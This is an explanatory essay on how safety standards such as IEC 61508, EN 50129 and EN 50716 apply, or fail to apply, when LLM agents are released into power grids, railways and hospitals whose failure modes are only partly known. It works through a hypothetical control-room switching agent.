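# Criteria for releasing an AI system into critical infrastructure when its failure modes are only partly characterized

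## What it means to release a component whose failures are only partly known

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity and water supply, railways, hospitals and communications networks. The organisations that run these systems constantly add and replace components, such as a relay in a substation, a signalling computer beside a railway line or an infusion pump on a ward. Before a component enters service, no manufacturer can list every way it might fail. Regulators and engineers have therefore worked out rules for admitting components anyway, and these rules differ a good deal between industries. Some of the same organisations have begun to try out software agents built on large language models, which the people who wrote those rules did not have in mind.

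An entry criterion is a condition a component must meet before it goes into service. An evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence needed to count that criterion as met. People can agree on a criterion and still disagree for years about the threshold. For an infusion pump, the criterion might be that the pump stops when air enters the line, and the threshold might be 300 bench trials without a failure.

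The stakes are highest for components in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems such as email and billing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts an AI failure at a bank, where a customer might get a needless fraud alert, with one in a control system at an electric or water utility, where customers might lose power or water. Governments have begun to issue guidance on AI in operational technology for this reason.

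A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM agent uses such a model to choose and carry out actions through tools, such as a database search, an order form in a hospital's record system or a command channel to a circuit breaker.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component can fail, and a dangerous failure is one that can lead to harm. A railway signal stuck at red only delays trains, but one stuck at green can cause a collision. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests LLM agents that can search patient records and place orders, describes a dangerous failure by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands were underactive because of a problem in the pituitary gland. The agent retrieved the relevant records but confidently reclassified the illness as a disease of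 the adrenal glands themselves because one hormone level was raised. It recommended a drug that her actual condition does not call for and that can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload.

Engineers also divide failures by origin. A random failure comes from hardware wearing out or breaking by chance, and a manufacturer who has observed thousands of identical relays can state its rate with some confidence. A systematic failure comes from a design fault and recurs whenever its trigger does. A backup running the same program gives little protection because it has the same fault. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Failures of LLM agents are systematic too, although they can look random because many language models choose their words partly by weighted random selection, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. The tendency to fail still lies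 in the model and the software around it, and every copy shares it.

### Three kinds of partial knowledge

"Partly known" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Sometimes engineers know the failure mode but not its rate. Every electric utility knows that its staff may operate the wrong switch. *Approaches to Error Avoidance* (2005), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American industry's research body, calls this the most common switching error. Its rate at a given utility is harder to determine. In *Switching Practices Survey*, Beare (2000) collected answers from 159 operating units of North American utilities and found that the smaller ones reported the most extreme error rates, both high and low, mostly because they handle few requests. A utility that handles 250 switching requests a year has a yearly error rate of either zero or at least 0.004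 per request, which is already high by the industry's standards. Beare points out that a zero from such a utility may reflect good practice or too few requests for its flaws to cause an error; more requests would show which.

In other cases engineers know the failure mode but not what triggers it. On August 14, 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in North America without power. A US-Canadian task force found that a control-room alarm had failed at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, so operators did not know that three high-voltage lines were out of service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The alarm software came from General Electric. GE Energy (2004) objected to accounts that named its software as the cause of the blackout, and the task force laid much of the blame on FirstEnergy, so the alarm failure is better described as a contributing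 factor.

After the blackout, everyone concerned knew that the alarm program could fail, but nobody knew when it would fail again. The Register (2004) reported that a team went through about a million lines of code. The engineers had to slow the system down with deliberate delays while feeding it alarms to expose the fault. About eight weeks after the blackout, they identified a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches the same data first. During those eight weeks, trouble-free hours at other utilities would have been weak evidence of the program's reliability unless those hours had included the coincidence of alarms that could trigger the fault.

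Nobody had seen this failure mode before August 14. "It had never evidenced itself until that day," a FirstEnergy spokesman said in Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*. The system was in wide use at the time, so the fault had gone unnoticed through a good deal of ordinary service.

Thresholds are hardest to set for unseen failure modes, because a threshold requires something to count. If only a mode's rate is in doubt, testers can count trials and failures. If its trigger is in doubt, they can count the conditions they have tried and vary them deliberately, as the engineers in Florida did with their delays. For a mode nobody has imagined, testers have no event to look for and no condition to vary. A clean record is equally consistent with a component that has no such modes and one that has several whose triggers have not yet occurred. Further testing helps only to the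 extent that it introduces new situations, and ten thousand repetitions of a routine job introduce hardly any. Most industries therefore address the problem indirectly. They may require a more disciplined design process as the stakes rise, which is the idea behind safety integrity levels, or they may limit the damage that any malfunction could cause, including an unforeseen one.

### Where LLM agents stand in late 2026

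How much an unseen failure matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that advises gives a person information or a recommendation, and the person does the rest. An agent that prepares an action produces something like a filled-in order, which takes effect once a person approves it. An agent that carries out an action sends the command itself. The last two differ by a single approval, which can be as brief as answering a yes-or-no question. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki's slides on a prototype assistant for control rooms, shows proposed steps such as redispatching generation put to the operator in this form.

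Most of the documented deployments are advisory. The largest in a grid control setting is probably that of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's transmission grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Each day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generation equipment out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a group of LLM agents now reviews over 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, flags anomalies and answers questions about procedures. Human reviewers keep the final authority. When the project was still a pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, two of the operator's staff, likewise wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI's suggestions would remain advisory. Khuhro is an executive at the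 company that sells the system, and the article gives processing times but not how often the agents miss a problem, which matters most for a decision about release.

Railways are at an earlier stage. East Japan Railway and Hitachi have completed a trial of agents that advise control-centre staff on how to isolate and fix faults in the system that manages Tokyo's commuter lines (Hitachi, *Railway Systems*, 2026). The agents combine a language model tuned for railway traffic control with fault scenarios modelled on how experienced controllers reason.

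Hospitals have gone a step further and use AI to prepare actions. Oracle Health's agent listens to a consultation and drafts clinical orders for a physician to review and approve, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, has given early customers a platform for building agents that can "reason and act" across a hospital's work. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) puts its wide release in 2027. Most of what those customers have built so far is modest. ECU Health in North Carolina uses one agent to summarise records for the nurses who arrange patient transfers, and it reports no hallucinations (invented facts) since the launch, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health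 Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026). Without the number of summaries and an account of how anyone checked them, that zero is as ambiguous as the zeros in the switching survey.

None of the LLM systems just described switches grid equipment by itself, but some other AI systems do act on a live grid. In the clearest recent case, on June 12, 2026, a dispatch agent in a county of China's Zhejiang province responded to a surge of solar power by ordering hydropower units to halt and changing the operating mode of five local lines. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) attributes the response to reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by trial and reward, and does not describe the agent as an LLM agent.

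Regulators do not yet know all the ways AI is in use. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). Its order lists hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness" among the risks. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought that most of the utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If that is right, many utilities could not currently rebuild the events of a failure and trace it to its trigger, as the alarm investigators did in 2003.

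### An invented example: the control-room agent

Thresholds from different industries are easier to compare when they apply to the same system. The example here is a hypothetical LLM agent that handles switching requests in the control room of one transmission company. No company is known to run such an agent with the authority described below.

Switching is the work of opening and closing the devices that connect parts of a grid. When a crew needs to repair a line, it asks the control room to isolate the line, and someone writes a switching order. *Avoid miscues during electrical switching through written procedures and safe work practices* (Hill and L'Esperance, 2013) describes this order as a step-by-step plan of the actions needed to energize, de-energize, isolate or reconfigure an electrical system. US workplace safety rules, which EPRI quotes, require the employer to open and tag every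 switch through which current could reach the crew. The employer must also disable any automatic or remote control that could close a switch again, unless the equipment's design does not allow this. EPRI also recommends that at least one independent person review and sign each set of instructions. When the work is over, a second order removes these protections and restores the current.

The control-room agent checks each request against the state of the grid and the record of who is working where, writes the order and, if it has permission to act, issues it. Its dangerous failure is an order that would energize equipment people are working on. Suppose two crews are working on the same line and one reports that it has finished. The agent takes the report to cover both crews and orders the line back into service. The order counts as a dangerous failure even if a tag, a disabled switch or an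 alert colleague stops it from taking effect, because the agent has still failed. If the agent wrongly refuses a request or stops to ask for help, the result is usually a delay, which is a safe failure.

One way to reduce the danger is to restrict the task. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to write switching plans for the power cuts that utilities make to prevent wildfires, in a fixed format that other software can easily check. The plans only open lines, so the model cannot put current back into one. The control-room agent has no such restriction, because half of its job is returning equipment to service.

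It handles 50 requests a day, round the clock, or about 2.1 an hour and 18,250 a year. This is a heavy load for a single control room, since only 7 of the 147 units that gave a figure in the switching survey handled more than 10,000 requests a year.

The same survey gives a rough idea of how often humans make errors. Beare excluded utilities with very few requests, then compared the 28 with the lowest error rates to the 28 with the highest. Rates ranged from 0 to 0.001 errors per request in the first group and from 0.0024 to 0.048 in the second. At 18,250 requests a year, a rate of 0.001 means about 18 errors and a rate of 0.0024 about 44. These figures are more than 25 years old and come from utilities that chose to reply. They also cover much more than the agent's dangerous failure, since most utilities counted any breach of procedure, damage to equipment or loss of supply to customers.

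The acceptable rate for the dangerous failure alone has to be far lower. One such order a year would be about 0.000055 per request, roughly one-eighteenth of the 0.001 at the upper end of the better group, and few control-room managers would accept even that. A rate this low would also be hard to measure, because a year of service would produce one event on average, and more than a third of years would produce none.

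A company that wanted to install the agent would thus have to decide before seeing many, or perhaps any, of the failures that matter. What evidence, and how much, should it have to produce before it allows such an agent to act?

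## Safety integrity levels

Engineers in many industries would start from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system doing its job when something goes wrong. For example, a sensor that stops a machine when someone opens the gate in its fence counts as functional safety, but the fence itself does not. Railways, process plants and machine builders have their own standards modelled on IEC 61508. All these standards require a protective system to be more dependable the more risk it has to remove.

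### From a hazard to a level

Before choosing how to protect the equipment, engineers list its hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the consequences of each would be, and decide how much they must reduce the risk (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, *Software safety*, 2010). They then assign that reduction to a safety function, an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular hazardous event threatens. The size of the reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), which ranges from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4.

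Suppose a steam turbine's ordinary speed control fails about once in ten years, and without further protection the rotor would then spin too fast and burst. If the owner will accept a burst no more than once in 2,000 years, the risk has to fall by a factor of 200. The engineers assign the whole reduction to a valve that cuts off the steam when the turbine overspeeds. The valve may therefore fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005, which makes it a SIL 2 function. In general, the permitted probability of failure on demand is the tolerable hazard rate divided by the demand rate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reprints IEC guidance that starts from these two quantities.

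This division works for a function that sits idle for long periods. A function in frequent use gets so many chances to fail that the standard sets its limit per hour instead, and the hazard rate is then simply the rate of dangerous failures. The dividing line is one demand a year. Intertek (2026) gives the bounds from the 2010 edition, which is still in force:

| Level | At most one demand a year: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | More frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
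|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. A SIL 4 function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Nobody may claim a failure rate below the SIL 4 range for a single system, because the committee considers that range the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

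A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve. The draft scope of the standard's next edition, reproduced in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, includes a note that the standard does not give a final SIL for part of a function. A supplier therefore could not properly sell a language model, or any other single component, as "SIL 2".

### What SIL 1 would allow the control-room agent

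The control-room agent works round the clock, so the hourly column applies. Suppose the company will accept at most one electrocution from the agent's dangerous orders every 2,000 years, and that tags, disabled switches and alert colleagues stop 99 out of 100 of them. The agent may then issue at most one dangerous order every 20 years, which is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ an hour and falls within SIL 1. If the company could not count on those safeguards, the limit would be a hundred times lower and the agent would need SIL 3.

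Even SIL 1 is demanding for this agent. The SIL 1 ceiling is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. The agent handles 50 requests a day, or about 2.1 an hour, so the ceiling is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 208,000 requests, or one in just over eleven years. One dangerous order a year would be about eleven times the SIL 1 ceiling. The limit is one dangerous failure in 2.08 million requests at SIL 2 and one in 208 million at SIL 4.

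Because the limit is hourly, the failure rate allowed per request falls as the workload grows. If the company gave the agent 500 requests a day, the agent would have to fail one-tenth as often per request to stay at the same level.

### Calculated hardware, prescribed software

The maker of the turbine's valve has to deal with random and systematic failures separately, and calculates the probability of random hardware failures. Suppose records of identical valves show one dangerous failure per million hours. A stuck valve goes unnoticed until someone tests it. With a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the probability that the valve is stuck when the turbine needs it is about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0044. This just meets the limit of 0.005, and testing twice a year would halve the probability.

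No such sum exists for a mistake in the program that tells the valve when to close. Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, instead lists development techniques and grades them for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The techniques include coding rules, tests of individual modules, static analysis (checking code without running it) and mathematical proof. Developers must apply them more rigorously at higher levels. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* counts over 200 requirements in the standard that contribute to 16 desirable properties of safety software, including completeness, predictability and freedom from ambiguity. The developers' evidence is mostly a record that they did this work, along with the resulting test results and analyses.

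The standard links this record to the numbers in the table by a convention. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition of Part 3, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but a developer who has met all the requirements may treat the target failure rate as achieved. The draft bases the requirements on industry experience and judgement.

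### The objection that a software SIL certifies a process

For software, a SIL certifies how a team worked, and nobody has measured the corresponding failure rate. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, traces this problem to the concept's history. Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced levels of safety integrity because people thought systematic failures could not be treated probabilistically. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels, but Bishop finds "no technical basis" for linking those rates to the recommended techniques.

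Bishop tested the link between SIL development processes and failure rates on a real safety-related system of about 200,000 lines of code, whose developers had followed a SIL 1 process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained. He then used a worst-case formula to convert remaining faults into a failure rate. A fault that often causes failures will probably show up in testing, and one that rarely causes them adds little risk. The worst faults lie in between, and after T hours of testing each contributes at most 1/(eT) failures an hour, where e is about 2.718, so N remaining faults contribute at most N/(eT). The final test lasted 1,060 hours, which gives a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

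The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which suggests that the bound was cautious but is far too little evidence to show 100,000 hours. Other safeguards still made the system acceptable. Bishop also points out that longer programs tend to have more faults, so techniques that are enough for a small program may be inadequate for a large one.

Habli and colleagues quote two other safety specialists with similar views. Redmill regards the choice of techniques for each level as a set of value judgements. McDermid calls the evidence inconclusive but doubts that the processes for higher levels produce software that fails less often.

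The main argument against requiring measured failure rates is practical. Habli and colleagues report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ an hour, but even the highest rate SIL 1 allows is ten times lower than that. They cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing for a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour would take 114,155 years. A regulator who required such measurements would have to refuse nearly all safety software, including programs that have run for decades without harm. Disciplined development also produces evidence about the program itself, such as proofs and test results. Habli and colleagues would keep that evidence but require developers to argue explicitly, for each safety function, why it justifies confidence in how the program will behave.

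Service experience offers limited support for the convention. Railway signalling also uses SILs, and Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, found figures for about 710 million equipment-hours of SIL 4 signalling service, with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. However, the SIL 4 limit applies to unsafe failures, most of which do no harm and go unreported. Short knew of two or three at first hand. He estimated the rest from cases of trains passing a red signal, about one in 500 of which had led to an accident in Britain. On that basis, the unsafe failure rate could be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is the SIL 2 range.

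When Short added rough guesses for equipment he could not count, his estimate fell to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4. He calls the data insufficient for a definite conclusion. They show that people who followed these methods have built very safe signalling, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much of that safety comes from the methods. The data also cover only conventional programs, so this track record does not carry over to a model that learned its behaviour from data.

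### Why a language model does not fit the prescribed techniques

The techniques in Part 3 assume that developers specify what the software must do, then design it, then code it. An assessor can trace any safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. AI developers work in a different order. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, describes machine-learning functions as driven less by specifications and more by the data that define their behaviour. It lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the obstacles to checking them.

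The control-room agent's main safety requirement is that it must never energize equipment while anyone is working on it. This is easy to state, but no one can fully specify how to recognise from crews' messages that everyone has finished. A crew may write "all done at our end", or answer a question about one line while working on another. The company wants a language model because it can handle messages that nobody anticipated, so a complete specification would remove much of the reason for using one.

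An assessor also cannot trace the requirement through the design. An LLM's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, and no identifiable group of them is known to implement the rule about crews. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that a model's design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Reviewing the design therefore reveals much less about behaviour than it does for ordinary software. Developers can still apply the prescribed techniques to the ordinary code around the model, and Khlaaf considers this worthwhile because faults there can also change what the model does.

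In an entry on architecture, the standard's software tables list artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) argues that this entry covers only AI that repairs or reorganises a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable, and not AI that performs the control function itself. This reading fits the wording, but it only removes an explicit objection. The other requirements still apply, including at SIL 1, and an LLM does not meet them. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise concludes that AI developers will need alternative safety arguments to fill the gap.

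### Charging the model's errors to the random-failure budget

Braband of Siemens Mobility, a maker of railway signalling, and Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company, propose one such alternative. Since a learned model behaves statistically, they would treat its errors as random failures and count them toward the numerical limit that normally covers only hardware failures.

Braband and Schäbe give the example of a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number. In each group the numbers follow a bell curve, and the classifier calls everything above a cut-off "right". Suppose calling a left object "right" is dangerous. The probability of this error, α, is the share of the left-hand curve above the cut-off. But the classifier estimates the curve's centre and width from a sample, so both may be wrong. They calculate α from the pessimistic end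 of the confidence interval for each, then add γ, the probability that the true value lies outside its interval, once for the centre and once for the width.

A SIL 1 function with rare demands may fail on up to one demand in ten. Half of this allowance goes to the hardware and half to the classifier, so α + 2γ = 0.05. One solution is α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125, which requires 98.75 percent confidence in each estimate, a level that ordinary statistical methods can easily reach.

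The same split is far harder to meet for the control-room agent. Half of its SIL 1 allowance is one dangerous failure in 417,000 requests. α would get half of that, or one in 833,000, and γ would be about six in ten million. The company would need to be 99.99994 percent confident in each estimate, because this method counts doubt about the model against the same allowance as the model's errors.

Braband and Schäbe acknowledge other difficulties. They call the example academic because it assumes that the shape of the curves is known, which can't be taken for granted in practice. The training data must represent the conditions of use, and someone must detect the outliers. Errors also differ in importance, so counting them is not enough. The assessor must examine the model in depth, which is harder for more flexible models, and LLMs are among the most flexible.

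They therefore pose a smaller research challenge. Given points on a plane that belong to two classes, and no knowledge of the process that produced them, can anyone build a safety argument that satisfies a standard such as IEC 61508? If no one can, they conclude that at least some kinds of AI cannot be used for safety functions.

Khlaaf would object to the proposal's basic premise. She argues that software failures have causes in the design, and that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help to find those causes. Short's view is more favourable to Braband and Schäbe. He writes that every failure has a cause and looks random to anyone who does not know it, and that failures differ in how well people can predict their probability. If he is right, the method can work as long as someone knows how often the triggers occur.

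That condition is serious for the agent. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 requests, two crews share a line and only one has finished, and that the agent misreads one in 50 of these cases. It then fails once in 500,000 requests, which is within its half of the budget. If a season of storm repairs doubles the share of such cases, it fails once in 250,000 requests and exceeds the budget, even though the agent has not changed.

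Braband and Schäbe also describe two ways to avoid the calculation. If a risk analysis shows that the AI's errors have no critical consequences, the AI needs no SIL. Otherwise, a simpler conventional system with the necessary SIL can check every dangerous decision and block the bad ones. In the control room, this could be a program that blocks commands to energize a line while any crew's work permit is open. The SIL would then apply to that program, and the company would not need a figure for the model.

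### Khlaaf's limits on carrying SILs over to AI

Khlaaf names two limits on applying these methods to AI. First, a risk assessment must come before any SIL, but AI models are large and partly random in their behaviour, so they fail in new ways that engineers cannot quantify as they do for control equipment. This makes it hard to say what risk from a given hazard is tolerable. Second, static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing, which engineers use to gain confidence in software, do not carry over to learned models, and replacements are missing or unfinished.

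Risk assessment is less limited for the control-room agent than for a general-purpose chatbot, because the company knows which event it fears most and can decide how often it would accept that event, whatever makes the agent fail. Khlaaf recommends narrowing the question in this way by defining an operational design domain, the specific conditions in which a system is meant to work, since assessing a general model for every possible use is intractable. One control room and one kind of request make a fairly narrow domain. But a narrow domain does not supply the missing techniques, so the company could determine that its agent needs SIL 1 and still have no accepted way to show that the model achieves it.

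### The third edition

The IEC is about to replace the 2010 edition. The final vote on the general requirements closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026), as did the vote on the software part. Both parts were still listed as in development afterward, and Analog Devices expects the new edition in late 2026 or early 2027. The new edition separates the SIL a function requires from the "systematic capability" its developers have achieved, meaning the degree of confidence that they have avoided and controlled systematic faults. This makes it easier to see which part of a claim rests on calculation and which on process, but it does not supply the missing failure rate for software.

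The new edition also covers AI, which it sorts into technology classes. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough but other suitable methods can fill the gaps, and class III is AI for which no such methods are known. The 2025 draft of the general requirements applies to class I, and to class II in combination with a separate ISO/IEC specification, part of which was still in draft in April 2026. For class III, it states only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software. The draft of Part 3 also mentions class III in its scope, so the final wording may differ. An LLM that interprets crews' messages would probably belong in class III today. Under the draft general requirements, the company could then claim a SIL for the servers that run the model, but not for the model that determines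 whether a line is safe to energize.

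## Rail signalling: tolerable hazard rates and three ways to accept something new

European railways also grade safety functions by SIL, but the law on new railway equipment starts from the hazard. It gives a company three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, only one of which requires estimating the risk. The other two look promising for an AI system whose failure rate nobody knows.

As a test case, suppose an LLM agent reads the timetable and the messages that reach the control centre about delays, faults and closures, then requests routes on the signaller's behalf. A route is a stretch of track, with its points and signals, that the signalling system reserves for one train. An interlocking, a separate system usually built to SIL 4, grants each request only if the route conflicts with no other train and the points are in position.

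### From a tolerable hazard rate to a SIL

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest hourly rate at which a railway function may cause a given hazard. Acmena, an Australian consultancy, gives the example of a signalling system that fails to detect a train. The railway tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁸ such failures an hour across the whole system. Eight interlocking units, 60 axle counters (which detect trains by counting wheels), a power supply and a communications link could each cause the hazard. If these 70 units share the allowance equally, each may fail dangerously at most 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. Engineers then read the SIL from the same hourly bands as in IEC 61508, which Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Here, each unit's limit is slightly stricter than the SIL 4 band.

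*Conditions for authorising the use of systems incorporating machine learning algorithms* (2023), from France's railway safety authority, EPSF, summarises the common targets that EU law sets for electronic systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour. If it could lead directly to a fatal accident that typically affects very few people, the target is 10⁻⁷ an hour. A company may use a looser target if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. The control-room agent's dangerous failure would fall in the second category. If no safeguard could stop its order from reaching the crew, the rail target would allow one dangerous order in 20.8 million requests, or one in about 1,140 years.

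Machine-learning developers usually report accuracy, which is the share of decisions a model gets right, rather than a rate of errors per hour. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, write that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent. A model that makes one decision an hour and is right 99 percent of the time makes 10⁻² errors an hour. If every error were dangerous, that rate would be a thousand times the SIL 1 ceiling.

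The conversion is easy to get wrong. Acmena suggests that a camera system reading trackside marker boards should miss at most 0.001 percent of them in any third of a second, and equates this with 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour. That figure comes from dividing 0.001 percent by 10,800, the number of thirds of a second in an hour. The correct step is to multiply, which gives about one missed board every nine hours if a board is always in view.

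### The safety case and its assessor

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the components of a safety case as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For an axle counter, the objective might be the hazard rate above. The evidence would include failure records and test results, and the argument would give the reasons they support that rate for this design. The scope might exclude track that floods. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because they do not show why those tests were the right ones.

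Under EN 50129, a safety case defines the system, reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, and refers to the safety cases of any components the system relies on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that people develop from the start of a project until they retire the system. Critics cited in *Safety cases for frontier AI* object that an adequate safety case is very difficult to write or review, so safety cases can give a false sense of assurance.

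Independent review is supposed to reduce that danger. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which contains the common safety method for railways, requires an assessment body to examine how the company managed the risks and what it concluded. The assessors may work for the company if they are independent and competent. The company can disagree with their report but must justify this in writing. After the review, it declares that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

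The full procedure applies only to significant changes. The company judges significance by the worst credible consequence, the novelty and complexity of the change, how hard it would be to monitor or reverse, and what else has changed recently. A railway could switch off the signaller's agent quite easily, but the agent's novelty and complexity would almost certainly make introducing it a significant change.

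The company may then follow a recognised code of practice, match a comparable reference system or estimate the risk explicitly. It can combine these routes, and the assessors must not impose one.

### Following a code of practice

A code of practice saves the most work, because the company may treat the risk from any hazard the code covers as acceptable without further analysis. The code must be relevant to the hazard and either widely recognised in the railway industry or justified to the assessors by the company.

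The obvious candidate for software is EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), published by CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. Its Table A.3 grades techniques for software architecture, including "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". At Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, the entry for this technique is a dash, meaning no recommendation for or against. At SIL 1 to SIL 4, the entry is "NR", meaning positively not recommended.

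Developers may still use a technique marked "NR" if they record their reasons and the assessor accepts them. But they lose the main advantage of following a code, which is that the assessor has to accept any combination of techniques the standard approves and checks only that developers applied it correctly. No approved combination includes machine learning. The row also starts at SIL 1 and is not limited to fault correction, so Braband and Schäbe's narrow reading of the IEC 61508 entry would not work here.

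The grade for the signaller's agent depends on what the agent is allowed to do. According to Acmena, railways often treat standard route requests as Basic Integrity because the interlocking checks them all. Other functions, such as blocking a line, may need SIL 1 or SIL 2. If a driver reports a fallen tree, the interlocking may have no sensor that detects it, so the signaller has to block the line. An agent that only requests routes would fall under the dash, and one that can also lift blocks would fall under "NR". Even the dash does not help the company much, because the lack of a recommendation on machine learning is not evidence that anyone has controlled its hazards.

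CENELEC has drafted an amendment, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. Committee members had until June 26, 2026 to comment, and iTeh lists publication for April 2027. Under the draft, Table A.3 is for functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. The draft adds guidance on using generative AI, including LLMs, to help write code, tests and documentation. Under that guidance, developers who use cloud-based tools should consider how to record model versions and reproduce results.

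The draft leaves the dash and the four "NR" entries as they are and adds no technical requirements. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, a notice of the proposal, explains that standards for AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage. The draft lists four problems that its authors are not confident can be solved with techniques that exist or are under development. Training data may be incomplete, nobody can know how much of the trained software a test has covered, and it is hard to confirm that the model has learned the right function. The fourth is adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to mislead the model, together with the model's lack of causal understanding. The amendment could thus give a supplier more confidence in using an LLM to draft test cases for an interlocking, but it would not help with the signaller's agent.

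### Matching a reference system

A reference system must have proved safe in service and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must also be similar to those of the new system. If it meets these tests, the company may accept the risks that the reference system covers and derive safety requirements from its record. American regulators compare some new medical devices with older ones in a similar way.

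Automatic route setting is a plausible reference system for the signaller's agent, because it requests routes from the same interlocking to keep trains to the timetable. But a conventional route-setting program applies fixed rules to structured data, while the agent interprets free text. The agent could read "tree clear of the northbound line" as clearance for both lines, an error the older program cannot make. Where a new system deviates from the reference, the company must show at least the same level of safety, using another reference system or one of the other two ways to accept a new system. The comparison with automatic route setting might therefore cover the exchange between agent and interlocking, but it would not cover the agent's reading of messages.

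A human signaller is another possible reference. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that railway engineers are already discussing the same idea for train drivers. Simple methods put a driver's error probability at 10⁻³ an hour, which would set a fairly high standard for a machine, but recent studies suggest that drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. A railway would face the same difficulty in establishing how often signallers misread messages, and the switching survey shows that human error rates can vary widely between organisations doing the same work.

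### Estimating the risk explicitly

Acmena considers a case similar to the signaller's agent, an automatic route-setting program that contains AI. The hazard is that the program keeps sending unsafe requests until the interlocking wrongly grants one. Railways have dealt with this by building conventional programs to SIL 2 and limiting repeated requests caused by hardware failures to 10⁻⁶ an hour. A deep-learning program cannot meet the railway software rules, which require source code that people can understand. Acmena therefore suggests a measured target for the AI, such as fewer than one unsafe request per 1,000 hours.

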